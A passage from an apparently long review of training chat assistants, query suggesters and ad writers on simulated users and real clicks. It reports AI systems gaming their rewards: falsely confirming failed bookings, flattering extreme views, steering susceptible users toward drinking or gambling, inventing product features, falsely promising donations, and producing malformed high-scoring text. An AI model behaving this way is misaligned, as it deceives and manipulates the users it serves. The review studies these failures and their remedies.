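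Simulated users can make an assistant's success rate look too low as well as too high. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) gave 18 of the retail tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. On tasks that the assistant had never completed with a simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with American participants. On tasks that it had completed 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39.0% of the time. The average gap between simulated and real success was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

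A developer therefore can't correct a simulated result by subtracting a fixed amount. The same assistant's success rate on the full set of retail tasks also ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%, depending on which language model played the customer. A team that changed simulators between two versions of a policy could mistake the effect of that change for an improvement in the policy.

### The Adobe image-search assistant

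*Improving Search through A3C Reinforcement Learning based Conversational Agent* (Aggarwal, Arora and colleagues, 2018) describes an early policy trained this way, for an assistant built at Adobe to help people find stock images. Such a search has no predefined correct answer, because a designer who wants a picture for a poster often starts with a vague idea and refines it while searching.

At each turn the policy chose one of 12 actions. Some helped with the search, such as showing results, asking where the user would use the image, or offering narrower categories. Others promoted the business, such as asking the user to sign up, suggesting a purchase or offering a discount. The policy based its choice on the last ten actions by each side, the relevance of the current results and the length of the conversation. Its total reward was

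$$R_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{completion}} + \sum_{t}\left(r_{\text{response}}(t) + r_{\text{auxiliary}}(t)\right)$$

The completion reward came once, at the end, if the search led to a download or purchase. The response reward depended on what the user did after each of the assistant's actions. It was high if the user refined the query at the assistant's suggestion, moderate if the user refined it unprompted, and low if the user refused the suggestion. The auxiliary reward counted four kinds of behaviour.

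| What earned a reward | Who mainly benefits |
|---|---|
| Download or purchase | Both sides, if the image is right; a purchase also brings in revenue |
| Following the assistant's suggestion | The searcher if the suggestion was to refine the query, the seller if it was to sign up |
| Clicking a result | The searcher, if the image is relevant, though a click on an unsuitable image also counts |
| Adding an image to the cart | Both sides |
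| Clicking a narrower category | The searcher |
| Signing up | The seller |

Only the completion reward comes close to measuring whether the searcher found an image, and it also reflects the seller's success. The auxiliary reward at each turn depended on the totals so far. If it equalled those totals, a click on the second turn would be counted nine times in a ten-turn search but only twice in a three-turn search, which would reward the policy for prolonging the search.

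The researchers built the simulated user from about 20 days of logs from a stock-photography marketplace. They translated each log entry into an action, such as a new query, a refined query or a click on a result, and calculated how often each action followed each sequence of recent actions. The simulated user chose its next action at random with those probabilities. Since the logs contained no conversations with an assistant, the researchers used people's responses to pop-up offers on the website to estimate how users would respond to the assistant's prompts.

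This simulated user could click, download and sign up as often as real visitors had, but it had no target image, and the simulation did not record whether an image suited the purpose of the search. The simulation could therefore show only that training raised the reward. The policy earned an average reward of about 1.0 per search, compared with 0.20 for one trained with an older algorithm.

Aggarwal and colleagues then asked 12 professional designers to find images for a poster of natural scenery, using both the assistant and the ordinary search page. On five-point scales, the designers gave the assistant an average of 2.58 for moving the search forward and 2.67 for choosing suitable actions. Four said it took longer than ordinary search, two said it was faster and six said it made no difference. Four found it easier to use and three found it harder. The researchers concluded that the assistant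 was "much more engaging", based on an average of 2.67 on a scale where 1 meant "as engaging as ordinary search". The scale had no option for "less engaging", and the researchers did not ask whether the designers had found a suitable image.

One published conversation with a real user shows how the seller's criteria for success can replace the searcher's. The user asks for pictures of hiking in the mountains, and the assistant replies by asking for an email address. The user gives one, which counts as a success under the reward formula.

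### Engagement in support and persuasion

In *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) applied the same approach to language models that write their own replies. They trained one model to give emotional support in Chinese and another to persuade people to donate to a children's charity. They defined engagement by how the conversation ended, not by how long it lasted. A person seeking support counted as engaged if they had fully expressed their negative thoughts and feelings. For the charity, engagement was the amount donated divided by the maximum of $2.

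The researchers first trained simulated users on 5,000 synthetic counselling sessions and 1,017 real attempts at persuasion. In the counselling task, the simulated user wrote down its emotional state along with each message, and a program searched that text for remaining negative feelings. To find good replies, the system generated three candidates at a turn, continued the conversation from promising ones, and passed the final score back to the replies that had led there. This produced pairs of better and worse replies to the same message, and the researchers trained the model to favour the better ones.

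In 128 test conversations with simulated users, the share of users counted as engaged rose from 64% to 80%, and the average donation rose from $0.58 to $1.29. The number of turns hardly changed, so a developer who measured only turns would have concluded that the training had little effect.

The same simulators supplied both the training scores and the test scores, so part of the gain may come from learning the simulators' quirks. Tests with people were small and covered only the support model. Over one week, five participants had 19 usable conversations with either the original or the trained version. They rated the original 7 out of 10 for supportiveness and the trained version 7.4. Their average willingness to use the model again was 7 for the original and 7.6 for the trained version. These differences are in the same direction as the simulated results, but they are too small to confirm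 those results with so few people.

The two definitions of engagement also differ in how well they fit the user's goal. Someone in distress may want to talk through their feelings, although a simulator's notes about its own mood are weak evidence that a real person would feel better. A donation, however, is the persuader's goal, and a person who learns about the charity and decides to keep the money has not had a worse conversation. In one of the paper's examples, the simulated user thanks the model for its information. In the training data, the preferred reply is not a plain "You're welcome!" but one in which the model says it will donate $2 and asks the user to do the same. The model's claim is false, because a language model has no $2 to give, but it happens to raise donations.

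### Ratings from a susceptible minority

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how far a model trained on user feedback could go in manipulating and deceiving users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model already trained to avoid harmful replies, and put it in four kinds of conversation: therapy, travel and event bookings, advice on risky choices, and politics. For most of these, a second copy of the model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down, trained the policy on both, and repeated the process.

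The researchers used only user satisfaction to decide when training was finished. They trained the policy until the simulated ratings stopped rising, then kept the version with the highest rating, as they expected a company would.

The booking task shows the flaw in this condition most clearly, because ratings rose although no user got a ticket. The booking tool always returned an error that the user couldn't see, and users gave low ratings when the policy admitted it. Within a few rounds of training, the policy learned to report that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In the political conversations, it learned to agree with even extreme opinions, a form of the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in April 2025.

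In the therapy conversations, the researchers varied the share of users who would reward harmful advice. These users' profiles described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up only 2% of the population, the policy learned to encourage their drinking, gambling or theft while still giving everyone else sensible advice. In another version, half the users were susceptible, and the only visible difference between the two groups was a liking for red or blue. The policy learned to use the colour preference to tell them apart, and did so faster.

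An average rating or a small audit can easily miss this harm. If 2% of users were susceptible and harmful advice raised their ratings from 3 to 9, the average over all users would rise by only 0.12 points. A reviewer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing none with a susceptible user. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also missed the harm, since the policy trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original model.

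The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing in conventional safety training did little, even when it made up three quarters of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, it ended the false confirmations, but the policy began discouraging users from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up is partly unrealistic. Real booking tools don't always fail, and in the advice task the simulated users enjoyed the harmful choices and rewarded the policy afterwards. The experiment shows that training on ratings can produce targeted manipulation if some users reward it, but not how many real users would. A longer simulation might have reduced the harm, because a traveller who arrives without a ticket is likely to complain. But the set-up could also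 understate the danger. Training became unstable in conversations of up to ten turns, so the researchers mostly studied conversations of one or two turns, which leave little room for gradual influence.

### Competing for a simulated audience

In the booking task, the policy could keep its rating only by hiding a failure. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether dishonesty would also increase when a model only had to be more appealing than a competitor. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. They based each text on a real product description, candidate biography or news article, and instructed the models to stay faithful to it. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, read two versions and chose the one they would buy, vote for or like.

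In one training method, the model learned to imitate the versions the majority chose. In the other, called text feedback, it also learned to predict the audience's comments. A separate model, GPT-4o, then checked 1,024 new texts of each kind for misconduct, such as misleading claims about a product or figures that weren't in the source.

Social media produced the clearest result. With text feedback, Qwen's posts beat the original model's 57.5% of the time, and the share containing unsupported figures rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts to 49. The evidence from sales is much weaker. Llama's pitches won 55.9% of the time after text feedback, and the share with misleading claims rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, which is about three more pitches in a thousand. Repeated checks of the original model's pitches varied by more than that. (The paper's abstract sets this 14% relative increase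 beside a 6.3% gain in sales, but the two figures come from different training methods.)

The rate of misconduct rose in 18 of the 20 combinations of two models, two methods and five kinds of misconduct. Both exceptions were for Llama on social media, where unsupported figures became less common as the posts became more popular.

The simulated audience had a large effect on the results. El and Zou first drew it from a collection of character biographies that included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. When they repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, sex, education, income and place of residence, the trained models still won more often. Populist language and misleading sales claims rose again, by an average of 19% and 18%. But unsupported figures in campaign statements didn't increase on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell by 6%. A developer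 who had tested only one audience would have misjudged how general the harm was.

El and Zou also tested the sales pitches on people, who chose the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons. That is 56.2%, very close to the 55.9% in simulation, so the simulated shoppers predicted human choices well here. Only 38 people made the 925 choices, however, so the true uncertainty is larger than the published p-value implies. The participants said only which description would make them more likely to buy. They never received the product, so they couldn't find out whether the pitch was accurate, and the study doesn't test whether they would have punished a misleading claim afterwards. El and Zou suggest that real users might do so, since they can draw on outside knowledge.

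### Judging after the consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, made that later judgement part of training. They studied chatbots that advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In a typical case, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and must choose among three sets. The chatbot can see the full specifications but the customer can't. This gives an exact measure of how well the customer did:

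$$U=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the customer buys nothing}\\ -1 & \text{if the purchase lacks the required feature}\\ \dfrac{\text{lowest price of a suitable option}}{\text{price paid}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If the suitable sets cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the dearer one scores 0.77.

The researchers first trained chatbots in the usual way, on 10,000 comparisons in which a simulated customer said which of two shops had given more satisfactory service. The customer judged at the end of the conversation, before learning whether the purchase was suitable. With Llama-2-7B as the chatbot, satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while average utility fell to −0.71, so on average customers would have done better to buy nothing. The chatbot had learned to claim that televisions had features they lacked.

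A customer who judges straight after the conversation has to predict how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that prediction. Liang and colleagues express the difference as two expected values:

$$V_{\text{before}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}[U(s)],\qquad V_{\text{after}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}[U(s)]$$

Here, s is the true state of affairs, such as whether the television has 8K resolution. The distribution b describes what the customer believes after the conversation, and P comes from a separate model of the world that doesn't depend on the chatbot's claims. If a chatbot convinces a customer that the cheapest set is 95% likely to be suitable, the customer expects a utility of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. If only 20% of such sets are suitable, the average utility is 0.20 − 0.80 = −0.60. A more persuasive false claim raises the utility the customer expects but not the average utility.

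The remedy, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, has the simulated customer choose a product and learn whether it meets the requirement before giving a judgement. With this change, satisfaction fell to 0.41 but utility rose to 0.18. A developer who selected policies by satisfaction would have rejected the version that served customers better.

The delay has to be long enough for the consequences to appear. Liang and colleagues prove that if the judge sees N steps after the conversation, the error in comparing two policies is at most γᴺ⁺¹(r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ), where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the error is at most 9 when the judge sees no further steps, about 1.1 after 20 steps and less than 0.05 after 50. A shopper can discover a missing feature within a day, but the value of a course may take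 months to become clear.

The researchers then tested two versions of a Llama-3-8B chatbot on 200 people, half with each version. Participants received a shopping requirement, asked about the products and decided whether to buy. They rated the service, learned whether their purchase was suitable, and rated the service again.

| Measure | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on judgements after the outcome |
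|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings differ by 0.05, well within a margin of error of about 0.28, so a release test based on them could not have distinguished the two chatbots. The later ratings differ clearly. The study is stronger evidence than the simulations alone, because people made the choices and the researchers knew what each person needed. But it was a role-play, and participants spent none of their own money and chose from a few set questions with prepared answers. Real shoppers can check a specification elsewhere, so the study may exaggerate the harm.

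Liang and colleagues also compared their simulated customer directly with people. In each of ten scenarios, 30 participants said which of two shops they preferred, and the simulated customer agreed with the majority every time. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because a simulator that agreed with the majority only three quarters of the time would still match it in all ten scenarios about once in eighteen attempts. The comparison also ignores participants who disagreed with the majority, and in the therapy experiment the 2% who differed from everyone else were the ones harmed.

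Delayed judgement also works only for consequences the customer can see. In one of the paper's examples, a customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models have them, at $770 and $950. The chatbot trained with hindsight mentions only the $950 one, and the customer buys it. The racks adjust as promised, so the customer has no reason to complain and never learns that another suitable machine cost $180 less.

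## Query suggestions and adverts trained on real clicks

Several large companies have trained dialogue policies on the logs of live products, then used clicks again to judge the results. Experimenters can check whether a purchase met a customer's requirements if they invented those requirements themselves, but they cannot check this from the logs, which record only what the system showed and what people clicked. Most of these policies write the suggested questions that appear beneath a chatbot's answer. Such a policy is narrow because it chooses what the system shows next but leaves the answers to another model.

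### Ant Financial's clarifying labels

An early system of this kind used clicks only for testing. *Interactive Question Clarification in Dialogue via Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2020) describes a customer-service policy at the Chinese company Ant Financial. Customers often type vague questions such as "How to apply", which could refer to a credit card, a loan or a QR code. Such questions came up in up to 30% of sessions, and many needed a human agent. When the system detects one, the policy picks six short labels from more than 1,000. The customer clicks a label, and the system adds it to the question and looks up the three closest matches among its stored questions.

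The policy learned from the judgement of ten experts, who worked in pairs to mark what each of 40,000 vague questions could mean. The reward combined the share of those meanings that the labels covered with the information gain, which measures how far a click would narrow the possibilities. For the question "How to apply", the label "apply" covers every meaning, but clicking it doesn't narrow them down. The labels "credit card", "loan" and "QR code" together cover the same meanings, and a click on any one of them shows which the customer meant.

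Hu and colleagues compared candidate policies on the experts' data, then tested the best ones live for two weeks. With the coverage reward alone, customers clicked a label 62.61% of the time and the system passed 14.51% of conversations to human agents. With both parts of the reward, the click-through rate was 66.36% and the transfer rate was 14.20%. A version without labels transferred 15.40% of conversations. The team kept the best performer online.

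The two measures agreed, which suggests that clicks on these labels did reflect progress towards an answer. But the evidence from transfers is weak. The two trained policies differ by only 0.31 points, and by the usual sample-size formula, detecting that gap reliably would require about 200,000 conversations with each. Hu and colleagues give neither the number of conversations nor a margin of error. The transfer rate also doesn't count customers who gave up without asking for a person.

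### How Baidu trained on clicks

Five years later, researchers at the Chinese search company Baidu made clicks the training target. In *CTR-Guided Generative Query Suggestion in Conversational Search*, Min, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe GQS, a system they applied to two tasks in Baidu's AI assistant. In Task 1, it writes three follow-up questions to show beneath an answer. In Task 2, it suggests about eight short instructions, such as "shorter" or "more elegant", to someone who has asked for creative writing.

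The first component is a click predictor, a small language model that estimates the chance a user will click a given suggestion. Its inputs include the user's question, the assistant's answer, a summary of the conversation, a profile of the user, questions that often occur together in search logs, and the suggestions already in the list. It also receives each suggestion's place in the list, so it can learn how much of the click rate is due to position bias. The researchers trained it on 14 days of click logs.

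The second component turns these predictions into training data. For each conversation, the policy writes several candidate lists, and the system scores a list Y by adding up the predicted click probabilities of its suggestions, r(Y) = Σ p̂(q_j). It discards lists whose suggestions are too similar and takes the highest-scoring survivor as the preferred list, Y⁺. The rejected list, Y⁻, comes from those scoring more than two standard deviations below the average. Training then uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that makes the preferred list more probable relative to the rejected one:

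$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\alpha\,\log S\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(Y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(Y^+)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(Y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(Y^-)}\right),\qquad \alpha=S\big(\gamma\,[\,r(Y^+)-r(Y^-)\,]\big)$$

Training minimizes this loss. S is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, π is the policy in training, π_ref is a frozen earlier copy, and β and γ are constants. The weight α increases with the gap between the predicted click rates of the two lists, so the policy learns most from the pairs with the largest gaps. If γ were 10, a gap of 0.3 would give a weight of 0.95 and a gap of 0.02 a weight of 0.55.

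A third component keeps the lists varied. The system builds a second set of pairs, in which both lists have similar predicted click rates but one is much more varied, and trains the policy to prefer that one. The loss on these pairs has a tenth of the weight of the click loss.

The last component deals with a problem that training itself creates. The predictor learned from clicks on the old policy's suggestions, and each round of training makes the new policy's suggestions less like those. Collecting fresh clicks takes time, so the system retrains the predictor on the old ones, giving each logged list the weight

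$$w(Y)=\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\pi_t(Y)}{\pi_0(Y)},\;1-\varepsilon,\;1+\varepsilon\right)$$

where π₀ is the policy that wrote the logged lists and π_t is the current one. Lists that the current policy would be likely to write therefore count for more. This is the same kind of weighting that developers use to estimate a new policy's CTR from old logs. Clipping keeps the weights within ε of 1, which stops a few lists from dominating but leaves part of the mismatch uncorrected.

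Recalibration accounted for much of the later improvement. In Task 1, the CTR gain rose from 63.05% to 70.50% over several rounds when the researchers recalibrated the predictor, but only to 64.08% when they left it fixed. CTR stopped improving after the third round, and in Task 2 the gain fell from 30.72% to 30.11%. Min and colleagues recommend a moderate number of rounds. Adding training pairs also made little difference beyond ten thousand. The gain was 11% with ten pairs, 64% with a thousand and 70.36% with ten thousand, and using a hundred thousand added only 0.03 points.

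### Noisy clicks and repetitive suggestions

Four of the policies that Min and colleagues compared show what each part of the method contributed. CTR is given relative to the starting model, and GPT-4o rated relevance and diversity out of 100.

| Training | Task 1 CTR | Task 1 relevance | Task 1 diversity | Task 2 CTR | Task 2 relevance | Task 2 diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 80.53 | 85.63 | 0 | 84.86 | 81.42 |
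| DPO on raw clicks | −1.42% | 80.91 | 83.94 | +1.54% | 84.65 | 76.78 |
| DPO on predicted CTR | +60.15% | 91.15 | 65.73 | +25.51% | 95.83 | 59.43 |
| Full GQS | +70.36% | 94.60 | 86.04 | +30.72% | 98.11 | 82.09 |

Training on raw clicks brought almost no improvement, and in Task 1 it slightly lowered CTR. The researchers blame noise, and simple arithmetic supports this explanation. Suppose one list has a 15% chance of getting a click and another has a 10% chance. If the system shows each list once, there is a 13.5% chance that only the better list gets a click and an 8.5% chance that only the worse one does. When only one list gets a click, treating it as the better list is therefore wrong 39% of the time. A predictor trained on many showings averages out much of this noise.

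Noise is only part of the explanation. Each predicted-CTR pair matches the best of several lists with one of the worst, so its two lists differ far more than a typical clicked list differs from an unclicked one. Raw clicks were also of some use with a simpler method. Training the model only to imitate clicked lists raised CTR in Task 1 by 4.61%.

The predicted-CTR policy shows that clicks are a useful but risky target. Relevance rose by more than ten points in each task, although the training did not reward it directly. People evidently tend to click suggestions related to their question, so a policy trained on clicks learns to stay on the subject. But diversity fell by about 20 points in each task. A suggestion must differ from the user's question, the other suggestions and what the assistant has already answered to score well on diversity.

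The scoring rule helps explain the drop. Suppose the predictor gives the best three distinct questions click chances of 10%, 8% and 6%, for a total of 24%. Three rewordings of the best question could total 30%, but a user who doesn't want the first version is unlikely to want the other two, so the real chance of a click stays close to 10%. The predictor's input includes the earlier suggestions in a list, so it could learn to score repeats lower. But the starting model seldom repeated itself, so its logs probably contained few examples of repeats.

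The developers fixed the repetition with little or no loss of clicks. Raising the weight on the diversity loss from almost zero to the chosen value increased diversity in Task 1 from 66.22 to 86.04, and the chosen weight drew slightly more clicks than one ten times as large. Min and colleagues also found that removing the diversity component lowered CTR a little, so in this case variety and clicks did not conflict. However, the developers had to know that repetition was a problem before they could correct it, and they could not have learned this from CTR alone, since it had risen by 60%.

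### Predicted gains and live gains

The same group had run into this problem a few months earlier. *From Prompting to Alignment* (Min, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier Baidu framework that also selected lists of suggestions by predicted CTR. Choosing the lists with the highest predicted CTR produced overlapping and sometimes identical suggestions. The suggestions also became longer, because the predictor scored longer questions higher. The team used a large language model to filter out duplicates, and paired preferred and rejected lists of similar length so that the policy would not learn to prefer longer suggestions.

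Without the duplicate filter, predicted CTR was slightly higher, but human graders judged the suggestions much less distinct than the starting model's. A developer who decided by predicted CTR alone would have removed the filter and released a worse product.

This framework defines its completion condition in terms of clicks, which is rare in published work. After each round of training, the system calculates the policy's average predicted CTR on a fixed set of test questions, and training ends when the improvement over the previous round falls below a threshold δ. Like the stopping rule for ELVIS, this rule tests only whether a number has stabilized. It also depends on the predictor being accurate for suggestions that the old policy would not have written.

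The predictor greatly overestimated the gains in click-through rate (CTR). In Task 1 it forecast a gain of 104% after one round and 120% after several, but the average gain in a seven-day live test was 63%. For the writing instructions, the forecast was 56% and the live gain 24%. For a third task, which suggests a question inside the search box, the figures were 78% and 42%. Min and colleagues explain that a predictor trained on clicks from the starting model has trouble with suggestions whose click rates are extremely high. Real clicks still rose substantially, so training had not passed the point at which the true CTR falls. But the stopping rule used the forecast, which was a poor measure of how much the real CTR had changed.

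That gap also affects how far the GQS results can be trusted. Min and colleagues mention large live tests of GQS but don't say whether the 70.36% comes from real clicks or from the predictor. If it is a prediction, the true gain may be much smaller.

Neither study measured anything after the click. In the live test of the earlier framework, the CTR gain grew over the seven days, and the researchers took this as a sign that users' experience had improved. The gain could also have grown because users were learning that the suggestions were there. The researchers note that some systems also record time spent and purchases, but say they used only clicks because clicks are the most widely available signal.

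### How ByteDance's policy gamed its reward

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Clicks to Preference*, trained a policy to write three suggestions at a time for Cici, an AI assistant from ByteDance. They state the goal as a formula:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{CTR}(Y)\big],\qquad Y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid h)$$

Here h is the conversation so far, Y is the list of three suggestions the policy writes for it, θ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters, and CTR(Y) is the chance that the user clicks any of the three. Elsewhere the researchers define a successful suggestion as one that leads to an answer that meets the user's need or takes the conversation somewhere useful, but the formula leaves out that answer.

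They first collected clicks on suggestions from a model that followed written instructions, then trained a second model to imitate the kind of suggestion people clicked. Next they trained a reward model on 950,000 pairs, each with a clicked suggestion and one that the same user had ignored. To limit position bias, they used only clicks on the second or third suggestion and paired each with an ignored suggestion higher up the list, because someone who passes over the first suggestion to click the third probably prefers it.

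Even these clicks are noisy, so the reward model gives each suggestion a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ that expresses uncertainty. The chance that suggestion w beats suggestion l is approximately

$$P(w\succ l)\approx S\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{1+0.39\,v}}\right)$$

where S is again the logistic function, Δ is w's mean score minus l's, and v is the sum of the two squared standard deviations. If w's mean score is one point higher, the estimate is 73% with no uncertainty, 68% if both standard deviations are 1, and 59% if both are 3. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the reward includes −σ, so the policy gains from suggestions about which the reward model is confident.

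Yin and colleagues found the click-based reward model far from sufficient on its own, so they combined it with other rewards. Simple rules check that there are exactly three suggestions, that they are in the user's language, that they don't share too many words and that none runs much over 12 words. A language model filters out meaningless suggestions, and a general-purpose reward model from another developer adds another score. The policy also loses reward for suggestions with high perplexity, meaning those to which the model that wrote the original suggestions assigns low probability. The click-based reward model learned from that model's suggestions, so it is likely to misjudge text that the model would rarely produce.

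The researchers set the initial weights for these rewards by logistic regression, then adjusted them by hand. During training, they increased the weight of any reward that fell and reduced the weight of any that dominated. They repeated this until every reward was rising steadily, which is a stricter condition than a rise in the click score or the total reward.

In seven-day live tests, each version served 5% of users. The imitation stage, the simplest, produced most of the improvement, raising CTR by 24.73% over the original instructions. Reinforcement learning with a conventional reward model increased the gain to 31.20%, and the version with uncertainty reached 34.03%. Yin and colleagues publish no margins of error, so it is hard to judge the gain of about three points from adding uncertainty. Across 100 conversations with three suggestions each, graders also rated 80 more suggestions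 as useful in the final version than in the original, which suggests that quality improved along with clicks.

With the full reward, graders preferred the trained policy to the original by a margin of 80 suggestions. Removing the perplexity penalty halved that margin to 40, and the policy sometimes wrote malformed strings that scored highly but were useless as suggestions. Removing the click-based reward model instead cut the margin to 44, so the penalty, which guards against gaming the reward, contributed about as much as the reward model.

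The reward model became less accurate as the policy changed, which helps explain why the penalty mattered. It identified the clicked suggestion in 67.0% of new pairs written by the original model, but in 59.0% of pairs from a policy that had already trained on reward scores, where guessing would give 50%.

Yin and colleagues also tested which suggestions the reward model scored highly. For a user who had asked for ten questions about computers, "Make it more specific to a particular type of computer" scored 3.34, while the polite question "Can you focus on a particular type of computer?" scored 0.14. When the researchers deleted "Make" from the first suggestion, the ungrammatical remainder still scored 2.56. The model seems to have learned to score suggestions more by certain words than by what the suggestions would do.

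It also gave high scores to all-purpose suggestions. "Make it more engaging" scored 2.51 after the request about computers and 1.14 after a request for an oath in Tagalog, where a livelier version probably wouldn't help much. A policy that maximised this score could offer the same few phrases to everyone.

These two kinds of failure need different remedies. Nobody would choose a malformed string, so its high score is an error in predicting clicks, which more data or a better model could correct. The preference for generic phrases may not be an error. Yin and colleagues believe it reflects real and frequent habits among Cici's users. If so, even a perfect click predictor would favour "Make it more engaging". Only a measure of whether the new answer was better could show that the suggestion had wasted the user's time, and the team did not report one.

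### Giving quality more weight than clicks

A newer system from Alibaba gives quality more weight than clicks. In *Generative Query Suggestion via Intent Coverage and Query-Level Credit Assignment*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) score each suggestion as

$$r = 0.6\,R_{\text{quality}} + 0.4\,R_{\text{CTR}}$$

R_CTR is the predicted chance of a click. R_quality is 1 if a language model finds that the suggestion passes every rule on a checklist, and 0 otherwise. The rules cover such things as grammar, relevance and outdated content.

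The system also handles repetition differently, because counting shared words can miss it. "How to learn Python" and "Python tutorials" share one word out of five but express the same wish. Liu and colleagues have a language model list the separate things a user might want next, and reward the policy for covering as many of them as possible. Each suggestion gets credit for its own quality, while all three share the reward for coverage.

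In a one-week live test, CTR was 48.24% higher than with a model that only followed written instructions, and 16.7% higher than with the version then in use. Human graders also preferred the new suggestions. Removing predicted clicks from the reward lowered the graders' score by 0.11, on a scale where 1 would mean that one version won every comparison, and removing the quality checklist lowered it by 0.09. Clicks evidently carried information about good suggestions that the checklist had missed, which is a better argument for using them than a rise in CTR.

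Liu and colleagues state that CTR is a proxy for engagement and doesn't directly measure satisfaction or task success. They rely on CTR and human grading, and leave measuring task completion to future work.

### Adverts on Facebook

The largest published test of a language model trained on clicks comes from advertising. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's AdLlama. (This is Daniel Jiang of Meta, not the Jiang of the ENIGMA paper.) An advertiser types a text, the model offers variations, and the advertiser chooses which to run. AdLlama is not a dialogue policy, but its developers also had to decide when to stop training on clicks.

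Facebook's records suit this purpose unusually well because advertisers had long tested several texts with the same picture, title and target audience. Any real difference in CTR within such a set therefore came from the text. The researchers made about 7 million pairs from texts that had each been shown at least 2,000 times, and trained a reward model to pick the text with the higher CTR in each pair.

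It picked correctly about 57% of the time, but the labels were uncertain. If two texts have true CTRs of 3.0% and 3.3% and Facebook shows each 2,000 times, the better one will have the higher measured CTR only about 71% of the time. Many texts were shown more than 2,000 times, so noise may explain only part of the low score.

The researchers then trained the model by reinforcement learning, with penalties for long texts and for moving too far from the original model. The reward kept rising, but the adverts eventually became repetitive or irrelevant. Jiang and colleagues recognised this as over-optimisation and chose an earlier version to release, using a second reward model trained on different data and a small set of human preference judgements. Although the company had millions of click comparisons, they did not use the click reward to decide when training was complete.

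A ten-week A/B test in early 2024 gave 34,849 advertisers either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate good adverts. Click-through rate was 6.7% higher with AdLlama, at roughly 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 13%, so we can be fairly confident that AdLlama raised the rate, but not by how much. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, which the researchers take as a sign of satisfaction. Advertisers could reject any text they disliked before the public saw it, which complicates the result.

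Jiang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that advertisers usually want conversions, such as purchases, and that the study used CTR because conversions are too rare to measure well. They still describe the CTR gain as a substantial improvement in the return on advertisers' money, which follows only if the additional clicks were about as valuable as the others. If purchases per click fell by 6.3%, the advertisers would sell no more than before. The researchers don't report purchases, or whether people who clicked found what the advert had promised.

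*CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a similar system with a more explicit test. Its objective is the difference in CTR between a generated advert and the human-written advert for the same product, and any generated text with a higher CTR in live use counts as a success. This controls for the product's popularity, but it makes the threshold depend on the skill of the original writer, so a poorly written advert is easy to beat.

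### Counting what follows the click

Of the systems trained or tested on clicks so far, only Ant Financial's has a published result for what happened after the click. Two live tests in online marketplaces also measured later outcomes, and they show how much those outcomes can differ.

*GRADE* (2025), on product search at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, compares two policies for ranking goods, neither of which holds a conversation. In a two-week test, the first raised CTR by 0.73% and the conversion rate by only 0.03%, while the second raised CTR by 0.60% and the conversion rate by 1.19%. Kuaishou released the second. Choosing by CTR alone would have meant releasing the first and losing nearly all the improvement in conversions.

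In the other test, clicks were a good guide. *LLM-Based Re-Ranking for Real Estate Search* (2026) reports a month-long A/B test of a conversational property-search assistant in which a language model reordered the results. CTR rose by 5.3%, and the number of property visits scheduled through the assistant rose by 4.8%. Such similar increases would be unlikely if the new order had mainly attracted clicks out of idle curiosity. A scheduled visit is still a proxy, since the property may turn out to be unsuitable, but arranging one takes more interest than clicking on a listing.

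## Live tests of whole conversations

Each reply in a conversation affects what the user says next, so replies are harder to test separately than clicks on a property listing. Developers who A/B test conversation models therefore assign each user to one model for the whole test and compare averages such as conversation length. They still have to decide which measure to compare and whether they want it to go up or down.

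### Shorter or longer

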